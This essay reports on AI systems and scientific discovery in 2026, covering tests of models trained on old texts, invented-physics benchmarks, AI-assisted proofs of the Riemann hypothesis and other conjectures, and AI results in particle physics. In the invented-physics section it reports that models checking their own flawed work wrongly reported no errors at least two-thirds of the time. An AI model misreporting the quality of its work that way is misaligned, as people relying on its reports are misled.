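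A model first trained on old texts can still pick up modern habits in later training. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to start teaching Talkie to converse, then had a version of Claude judge its answers. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. After this training, the smaller Talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern chatbot.

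### Hiding the names

Researchers can also disguise the question so that a model that has seen the answer doesn't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind on an open model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the physics. One pair was Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity. The researchers presented each episode with its real names, then with meaningless labels in place of every name, and then also without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The model answered each question twelve times, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

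| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than a coin toss except on relativity, and was right in only 17 of the 48 other trials. The relativity formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which gives the slowing of a moving clock when speed is measured as a fraction of the speed of light, is so famous that a model can recognise it even with the variables renamed. The model's success with the names showing therefore seems to come from having read the histories of these disputes.

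The result applies to one fairly small model and five episodes, and models several times stronger now exist. But it counts against using disguised relativity as an Einstein test. Disguise works least well for relativity, because a hundred years of textbooks have made its equations so easy to recognise.

In 2025, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues took a similar approach in *AInstein*, rewriting landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's technical terms and asking models to reconstruct the solutions. This requires more than choosing between two answers. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution and chooses which facts to include. A writer who mentions falling bodies and accelerating rooms, and leaves out everything else physicists were thinking about in 1907, has already done some of Einstein's work by picking out the relevant facts.

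### Physics that never existed

A model can't remember the laws of a newly invented world. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes in plain language what an eyewitness would see in three worlds with different laws. In the simplest, force is proportional to speed (F = *mv*) rather than to acceleration as in real physics (F = *ma*), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, called "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

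Each model read the descriptions and had to propose rules to explain them without using words such as "mass", "energy" or "Newton". In a fresh session, it turned its rules into a form that someone else could apply. It then predicted what would happen in new situations and looked for mistakes in its own work. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave each model five attempts in every world. All three have since had successors. A full pass required success at every stage except the final review.

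The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the F = *mv* world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's, and none in the Decay World. In the simplest world, they failed for different reasons. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but failed three because its list of rules was badly organised. Claude always found the rules, but garbled them twice when rewriting them. Gemini went back to Newton's law in four of its five attempts, although the descriptions contradicted it. Without the marks for organisation, the three models would have passed 9 of those 15 attempts.

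That is a respectable result. At least two of the models could drop a law they had met many times in training and find another that fitted the evidence, which critics often say language models can't do. But Zhang chose the dozen observations so that together they pointed to the rule. In 1907 Einstein had very few relevant facts among many irrelevant ones, and no assurance that there was a rule to find.

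The models had more trouble with the Decay World. They almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they had slipped back into ordinary physics. For example, if an orbit's size and period should both shrink by 1%, a model that falls back on Kepler's law will predict that the period shrinks by 1.5%. Across all three worlds, when a model reviewed an attempt of its own that contained an error, it wrongly reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

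### What a pass or a fail would prove

No model trained only on older text has passed the Einstein test, but the models tested so far were too weak for their failures to be much evidence of whether AI could pass it. A useful control would be a model as small as Machina Mirabilis, trained on recent text with one discovery removed. If it did just as badly at rediscovering that discovery, the cause would be the model's size rather than the age of its training text. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that even a good system might fail the test for lack of data and still make great discoveries with today's data.

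A model might also fail because it stopped too early. In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published the wrong equations for gravity. Around the same time, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity but predicted that gravity would not bend light. A model with a 1911 cutoff might well produce something like Nordström's theory. Strict examiners would have to fail the model, as they would have failed Einstein in 1914, though many physicists of the time would have considered its work excellent.

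A pass would mean much more, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training text. To check that, the examiners should publish the text and let outsiders search it. They would also have to count attempts, because one correct theory among ten thousand means little if the model can't pick it out. Someone also has to judge the theory by its consequences, because an empty theory can look successful. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of a rule that maps every state of a system to zero. The rule predicts the future of its own output perfectly, because zero stays zero, and it passed a standard check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. For general relativity, the obvious test is whether the theory predicts the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, which an empty theory can't do by accident.

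Rediscovering general relativity would be stronger evidence of Einstein's kind of talent than rediscovering special relativity. By 1905, Lorentz had most of the equations of special relativity, and Henri Poincaré was working along similar lines. General relativity was much further from what anyone else was doing. But the examiners would still have told the model which problem to work on. Hassabis said in the same conversation that taste, including the ability to ask the right question, is probably the hardest thing in science for machines to mimic. Einstein chose to work on gravity himself, and by his later account he did so against the advice of Planck, who told him that he would not succeed and that nobody would believe him if he did.

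Benrimoh and colleagues propose a further stage for systems that pass. They would train these systems on everything known today and give them unsolved problems. The training data would no longer need to be limited to old books, and the answers could not leak into it because nobody has written them down. The examiners would need a way to recognise a correct answer they had never seen, which is easiest in mathematics.

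## Are AI proofs of famous conjectures a sign of Einstein-level thinking?

AI developers began trying their models on unsolved problems before any system had passed the Einstein test, and in 2026 the models began to solve famous ones in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A sped-up Einstein ought to do best in mathematics, because he would not have to wait for observations, such as those made during an eclipse.

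In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable had found to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results. Four more results from October and November show more clearly what the machines contributed and what people did.

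### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. Its zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. For example, a standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below a large number *x* is never more than about √*x* · ln *x* / 25, which is 550 for a million.

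Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof, written in Lean with Claude, on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The work took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

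The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted the solutions of equations such as *y*² = *f*(*x*) in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most a small multiple of √*p*. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, *N* is at most *D*/*m*. One checks that a polynomial vanishes *m* times at a point by differentiating it.

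Nobody had carried Stepanov's argument over to the real problem because whole numbers cannot be differentiated. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that Alpöge devised a series of transformations to take the place of differentiation, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. The transformations are theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude suggested using a number of lifts equal to the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

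By this account, the human had the idea that made progress possible, and Alpöge was unusually well prepared to have it. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he said his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used. He has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so outsiders cannot divide the credit precisely.

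Alpöge's part somewhat resembles Einstein's in 1912, when Einstein knew what he wanted from a theory of gravity and asked Marcel Grossmann for the mathematics. Claude did much more than Grossmann, though, because some of the mathematics it supplied was new.

When Alpöge asked Claude to write the proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since compressed the Lean version to about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length, so most of that length was not essential to the argument. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown colleagues his draft months before.

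### Counting with a dial

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a collection of on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. A rule might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". There are 2ⁿ ways to set *n* switches, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that any method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ greater than zero. In effect, even the best method must do as much work as trying every setting of some fixed fraction of the switches.

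An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and the company checked the proof in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The model found an algorithm that counts the settings that obey all the rules, a task at least as hard as finding one. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the idea with an example small enough to check by hand.

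Suppose a hundred switches fall into two groups of fifty, and no rule mentions switches from both groups. You could then count the good settings of each group separately and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Hard puzzles do not split like this, because their rules tie all the switches together. OpenAI's model got around this by building a family of puzzles that includes the original and some others that do split.

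Suppose three switches are subject to two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules: the four with switch 2 on, and the one with switch 2 off and the other two on. The variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ stand for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each setting scores 1 for a rule it obeys and 0 for a rule it breaks. The product of its two scores is 1 if it obeys both rules and 0 otherwise, so the products for all eight settings add up to 5.

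We now replace *x*₂ in the second rule with the mixture (1 − *T*)*x*₂ + *Tx*₃, where *T* is a number we can vary. If switch 3 is on, the second rule holds for any *T*. Three of the four settings with switch 3 on also obey the first rule, so they contribute 3. If switch 3 is off, the second rule's score is (1 − *T*)*x*₂, so only the two settings with switch 2 on contribute, each adding 1 − *T*. The total is therefore 3 + 2(1 − *T*), or 5 − 2*T*.

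| Dial *T* | What the second rule reads | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | switch 2, or switch 3 | 5 |
| ½ | an equal mixture of switches 2 and 3, or switch 3 | 4 |
| 1 | switch 3 only | 3 |

At *T* = ½ the total does not count anything. At *T* = 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings between them and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. We want the total at *T* = 0, where the puzzle does not split. The total changes along a straight line, so its value and slope at *T* = 1 determine it everywhere. The slope is −2, so the total at *T* = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

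The slope is harder to compute, because when *T* is slightly away from 1 the second rule still depends a little on switch 2. In this example one can fix switch 2 on and then off, and in each case nothing joins the two teams. A large puzzle gives a complicated curve instead of a straight line, so the algorithm needs the curve's value, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on, at several positions of the dial. The teams also still influence each other through a few summaries, such as how many switches of team 3 are on, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of these. The hard part of the sixty-page proof is a construction that keeps the amount of computation low for all of these at once. The algorithm takes about 2 to the power of *Cn*(log log *n*)² / √log *n* steps, for some constant *C*. Since √log *n* grows faster than (log log *n*)², this is fewer steps,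 for large enough *n*, than an exhaustive search over any fixed fraction of the switches. An appendix to OpenAI's paper uses a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, to prove a slightly better bound with log log *n* in place of its square.

Most of the tools around the dial are old. Computer scientists have counted things by reconstructing polynomials since the 1970s, and Impagliazzo and Paturi helped to invent the step that reduces any puzzle to ones with few rules per switch. The new part is the gradual rewiring, which turns an unsplittable puzzle into one point on a curve whose other points are easier to calculate.

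Anthropic reported that one of its internal Claude models found the core of a different algorithm on the same day, with no human input. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it works. The algorithm turns the puzzle into a network of *K* nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table indexed by its strings. The task is to multiply one entry from each table and add up the products over all possible strings. Claude's method rewrites the condition that two nodes must agree on their shared string as a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats.

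Each round squares the number of nodes *K*, which doubles log *K*, and divides the exponent of the cost by about √2. The exponent therefore shrinks like 1/√log *K*, which explains why the two companies' very different algorithms ended up with the same square root.

Neither algorithm will speed up any real calculation. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant *C* in OpenAI's better bound were 3, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The constants they extracted from the appendix's proof, for puzzles with few rules per switch, are far worse. Majdoddin reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than trying every setting from 2^33,858 rules to about 2^420 for one class of puzzles, which is still about 10¹²⁶.

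### Waves and networks

OpenAI says its model needed two more days to prove the local smoothing conjecture. A Lean version of the proof followed on 19 October. Christopher Sogge made the conjecture in 1991, and it concerns how much smoother a wave must be on average over a stretch of time than at its worst moment. For example, a circular ripple that shrinks toward its centre piles up into a spike there and then spreads out again, so it is very rough only briefly.

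The result implies two other central conjectures. Elias Stein's restriction conjecture is about the patterns that waves make when their frequencies lie on a curved surface. Under the Kakeya conjecture, a region that contains a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. They had mostly used what they knew about needles to make progress on waves, whereas a proof of Sogge's conjecture settles the needle problem in every dimension.

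People chose the problem, and OpenAI's model supplied the proof. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company released the material directly so that researchers could examine it and prepare an explanation. The announcement is therefore good evidence of the model's strength but gives little evidence of how new its ideas are.

The fourth result came on 23 November, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. An electricity company faces this problem when it wants to connect a number of towns as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of each of *m* possible links. In 1995 computer scientists found a method that takes time proportional to *m* but relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one that doesn't use randomness but is slower by a factor of at most about four for any network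 people could build. The new algorithm removes that factor. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal intellectual intervention from them, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

The history of this problem shows how different a mathematical question can be from a practical one. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running time. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, then theirs has always run in time proportional to *m*.

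### How original are the ideas?

Experts have had to work hard to judge this because the models write proofs badly. Henry Yuen had worked on the problem that one OpenAI proof solved in August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof explains routine material at length and introduces the crucial step deep in the paper without comment. He adds that the Lean version gave him no understanding.

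The best evidence of an original idea comes from the October release. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations of the form *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *b*, modulo a large prime. According to the conjecture, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, such as 3-SAT.

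Proofs of this kind depend on a code, which writes a value with enough redundancy that a checker can detect cheating by reading a few symbols. Moshkovitz told Aaronson on the first night that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code", different from the two that specialists normally use, and called it "alien craziness". After about three weeks of study with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she described it as the Hadamard code, a standard one, with a noise test. So people can understand the invention, and part of it is familiar. But she identified the new code as the innovation, and she had spent about 17 years looking for a proof.

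Some of the problems may have been easier for the model than their fame suggests. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that once people knew which problems Astra had solved in August, they tried older models on one of them, and those solved it too.

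The reply is that the best mathematicians had tried and failed for decades. This is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which was not neglected, and for Unique Games. It is weaker for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since most researchers believed it and so had little reason to look for an algorithm that would disprove it. Ryan Williams of MIT, who did doubt it, felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

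These refutations also count against Thomas Wolf's expectation that AI would produce "yes-men on servers". Models disproved Erdős's conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis after training on papers that mostly assumed these were true. But someone had already stated each conjecture precisely, and a model can try to refute a precise statement as easily as it can try to prove one. By contrast, no physicist in 1907 had written down the claim that gravity differs from acceleration and asked for a counterexample.

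The October release also allows a rough comparison with Aaronson's thousandfold speed. He reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, using about three hours of computing for each one it solved, and he counts 372 major results. (Understanding AI puts the total at 706.) If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 32 hours per success. Someone working a thousand times slower would need about 16 years of full-time work for each result. Moshkovitz had spent about that long on Unique Games without proving it, though the average result was presumably easier. Many copies of the model may also have worked in parallel during those hours, so the figure measures output rather than serial speed.

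### Solving a problem and posing one

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's fluid-flow announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

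In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) reports that many critics found no clear request in the letter. He endorsed it anyway because he wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics. He has less sympathy for the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the October release and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. He invites readers to imagine G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan.

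A mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* made the medallists' point by imagining Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet saying that cancer can be cured. Nobody would be satisfied, because people want to learn something from the answer. The comparison is slightly unfair because these proofs include every step of the reasoning, even if the steps are hard to follow. But in each case somebody still has to work out why the result is true and explain it in a way that other people can use.

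The Riemann hypothesis shows how much of a mathematician's fame can come from posing a question. In his 1859 paper, which is only a few pages long, Riemann says he gave up looking for a proof after some brief attempts. The paper's main achievement was to connect the prime numbers with the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and number theorists have worked within that framework ever since. Terence Tao, one of the 25 signatories, said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's chain of theta lifts may be such a connection, but according to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and too rough to tell.

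In 1938 Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Einstein's own work on gravity supports this. Most of his contemporaries who thought about gravity tried to fit it into special relativity, and Gunnar Nordström succeeded quite well. Einstein instead asked why all bodies fall alike, and decided that the answer should be the foundation of his theory. The four results of autumn 2026 contain no comparable step by a machine. People had posed all four problems more than twenty years earlier.

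The response to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a small example of posing a problem. Hundreds of results depended on the hypothesis, so researchers needed a replacement, and several groups proposed a weaker version within days. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) then proved that the weaker version is equivalent to a hypothesis Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, and showed how to carry over many of the old results with only a slight loss. This work took judgement about what the field needs, and nobody could have specified in advance how to score it.

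AI systems may be closer to doing such work than the famous proofs suggest. Majdoddin turned Anthropic's algorithm into a general model of computation and proved limits on what some algorithms of its kind can achieve, with Claude models developing the proofs and drafting the text. He says the research questions were his, but also that he chose among "the directions proposed", which implies that the models made suggestions too.

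Nobody knows how to test this ability well. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February research roundup that evaluation will have to move from solving problems to generating questions. A program can check a proof in minutes, but mathematicians may need decades to learn whether a question was good. Models able to solve famous problems have existed for less than a year, so it would be surprising if one had already founded a field.

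### Pinker's doubts after the proofs

In June 2022, Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the things that larger language models might or might not produce by the end of the decade. They produced them more than three years early, which surprised nearly everyone. Tao had recently suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

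Within mathematics, Pinker was wrong to expect "just better and better gadgets" with no common ability behind them. OpenAI said its May proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies. According to Aaronson, a single model also produced the October release, which covered number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and theoretical computer science. It would be hard to explain why one system improved in all these fields at once if general mathematical ability were a meaningless idea.

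Pinker can fairly say that scaling alone did not produce these proofs. GPT-3 only predicted text, while its successors also have reasoning training, can work in large teams and can check their arguments in Lean. But they are still neural networks that absorb patterns from human writing and from problems with known answers, an approach he had called the wrong direction. His broader claim, that general intelligence does not exist, is harder to test with theorems. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

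Pinker's point about exponential search holds up better, even though the 3-SAT algorithms show that a search through exponentially many possibilities need not take exponential time. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends them to any search in which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. But the speedup is tiny. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms are consistent with Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis, which rules out even a method that needs 2 to the power of *n*^0.99 steps. For any search that people could carry out, a thousandfold faster machine trying every possibility still gets only about ten switches further.

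The models evidently did not find their proofs by trying every possibility. There are 10⁸⁰ possible lines of forty characters drawn from a hundred symbols, and even the compressed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines. Pinker said that the quality of mind that knows where to look is what counts. The models must have something that does the same job, at least in mathematics, and on several problems it worked better than the judgement of people who had spent their careers on them.

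They also had the great advantage of checking their work piece by piece, because Lean can confirm each lemma, or intermediate result, as soon as a model proves it. Einstein and Grossmann had no comparable way to find out that the equations they rejected were nearly right.

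## What has AI added to fundamental physics?

A fast mind can show its ability most easily in mathematics, but Aaronson imagined his AI rediscovering a theory in physics, Einstein's relativity. In July 2026, four researchers at the Technion in Israel and at MIT sorted discoveries in physics into three categories and looked for AI's contributions to each (Shalyt, Regev et al., *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*).

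### Three kinds of discovery

| Category | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A. New solution or capability | Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations | Prediction of protein structures and weather |
| B. New equation or law | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C. New mathematical framework or principle | General relativity | None |

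The boundaries are blurred. Schwarzschild's solution technically belongs in category A, but it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the whole theory.

Shalyt and colleagues attribute the empty last cell to the difficulty of judging ideas rather than to a lack of creativity in AI. They accept AlphaGo's move 37 and the counterexamples to the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures as creative, and they argue that a machine can easily generate enormous numbers of new ideas. It is harder to estimate how much work an idea will take, whether it is likely to be useful, and whether anyone could test it. Some physicists have a feel for this but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn it from.

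They also argue that AI has gone through the history of physics backwards. Mayan astronomers forecast eclipses from repeating cycles, without a law of motion. Kepler later found formulas that fitted the data, and Newton and his successors found principles from which the formulas follow. AI started at Kepler's stage, with programs such as BACON in the late 1970s, which searched tables of data for formulas. The most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, are closer to the Mayan stage, because they predict very accurately without producing a law.

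This comparison depends on which results one picks. The group's own table also puts in category B formulas that language models found in 2026, years after AlphaFold. Shalyt and colleagues admit that the order reflects what people chose to build and is not a universal rule. Most of the notable AI results in fundamental physics since then have come from language models, which write out their reasoning and produce formulas and proofs.

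### Formulas for colliding particles

The first of these results appeared in February. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Each possible outcome of a particle collision has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. Each gluon spins in one of two senses, called plus and minus. Physicists had long taken the amplitude to be zero at tree level, the simplest approximation, when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three colleagues found that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, but they could not find and prove a general formula.

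According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula, and a stronger internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the result by hand. Strominger said they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never.

Alex Lupsasca, one of the four and an OpenAI employee, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic, a competitor, was more reserved in its February roundup, describing the problem as well suited to language models, which are good at spotting structure in complicated expressions. It added that the main physical result is that the amplitude isn't zero, which would have been interesting even without the simple formula. SuperDataScience's *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs* notes that the formula holds only at tree level and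 in that special alignment.

Three weeks later the team extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that a class of graviton interactions can also occur, though physicists had assumed they could not. GPT-5.2 Pro started from only the gluon results, which suggests that it could extend an argument from one force to another once people had shown it the first case.

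A second kind of result is calculation. Matt von Hippel, who writes the blog 4gravitons and used to work on amplitudes, challenged AI companies to solve one of that field's big outstanding problems. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and longtime critic of string theory, describes what followed in *Some HEP-TH News* (2026). People at Anthropic asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve, gave it a one-sentence prompt and kept telling it to continue, including while they slept.

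The problem was to calculate, to nine loops, an amplitude for six particles in a simplified theory related to that of the strong force. Each additional loop makes the result more accurate but takes much more work. Claude's calculation cost one to two thousand dollars, and Lance Dixon, a specialist, had techniques that let him confirm the answer. As far as Woit could tell, Claude used only known methods.

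Physicists have also tested models on small, unpublished research problems. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, tried a model on a problem he had solved but kept to himself, and gathered more problems from colleagues. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), 35 researchers took part, and each problem would take a leading expert about a day.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under three dollars. Graders first scored it near 90%, but several of its supposed mistakes turned out to be errors in the physicists' answers. The problem it missed asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Raju doesn't plan a second set, because the contributors have already supplied the hardest questions they could. But *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) notes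 that the problems tested the use of known methods, not the ability to find something fundamentally new.

### The Standard Model on a grid

The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. It makes very accurate predictions, mostly by successive approximation, but nobody had a complete definition of it that did not rely on approximations. One way to define such a theory is to replace space and time with a grid of points, which makes the calculation finite, and then study what happens as the grid gets finer. This works well for the strong force. The weak force is much harder to treat this way because it acts only on particles that spin in the left-handed sense.

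The problem comes from the grid itself. On a grid with spacing *a*, the derivative in the equation for a particle such as an electron becomes a difference between neighbouring points, and its momentum *p* becomes sin(*ap*)/*a*. The two are nearly equal for small *p*. But the sine is also zero at *ap* = π, so a wave that changes sign at every grid point looks like another particle at rest. Both zeros occur in each of the four directions of space and time, so one particle becomes 2⁴ = 16.

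In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson got rid of the fifteen extra particles by adding a term that makes them very heavy, but the term mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. The strong force treats both alike, so the mixing does little harm there, but it makes the method fail for the weak force, which treats them differently.

In the 1990s physicists found a way to keep the two kinds separate, but with this method, which waves count as left-handed depends on the force field. For each configuration of the field, the sum over particles contains an undetermined phase, a kind of angle, and physicists have to choose all these angles consistently. In 1998 Martin Lüscher did this for the simplest kind of force, which resembles electromagnetism.

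Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist in Santa Barbara who is spending a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, extended this to the Standard Model in October. Craig (2026), *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, reconstructs a smooth force field from its values on the grid, samples it on finer and finer grids, and uses the differences between successive grids to fix the angles.

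Craig proposed refining the grid and, after several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and human experts, arrived at a proof he calls "Astra-led". He had the proof checked in Lean, tried a similar construction in two dimensions, and obtained an equivalent answer by a second route.

VentureBeat quotes him calling the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The result defines the theory on a grid, but he leaves open whether the grid theory becomes the right continuous theory as the spacing shrinks to zero.

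Edward Witten, one of the most influential theorists alive, soon published a simpler version in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), which credits Craig with overcoming the old difficulties "with the aid of several new ideas". Witten's version fills in the force field between the grid points and uses ordinary particles that are not on a grid, so the extra particles never appear. Stephen Hsu had found the same version independently. Witten explains that nobody will be computing with it soon, because such calculations normally choose field configurations at random, with the likelier ones coming up more often, and here the weights aren't positive numbers and can't serve as probabilities.

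Woit was less impressed. In *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), he calls the work a modest advance over Lüscher in a programme that physicists had mostly abandoned as unpromising. He knew of only three papers in 25 years that had tried to continue Lüscher's approach.

His point about neglect fits Witten's account, since several earlier proposals had roughly resembled the simpler version. The discovery looks like one that a fast Einstein would make in his first days, because it needed a great deal of careful thought and no new measurement. It doesn't belong in category C, because it gives a sounder footing to a theory that physicists completed in the 1970s without changing any of its principles.

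On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its models had written a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent. Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, is the type of theory that describes every known force except gravity. Physicists have long been content with it, but mathematicians wanted such a proof, according to 4 gravitons. The models wrote the proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished checking it in Lean on 16 October.

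The Clay Institute's million-dollar problem also asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, which the models did not provide. OpenAI announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model" as well. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit objects that the result has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their masses.

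### A proposal for quantum gravity

When physicists combine general relativity with quantum mechanics using the usual method of successive approximations, they get infinite answers. This also happens with the other forces, but a few measured constants are enough to absorb those infinities. With gravity, each further step needs new constants, so the method stops predicting anything at very short distances.

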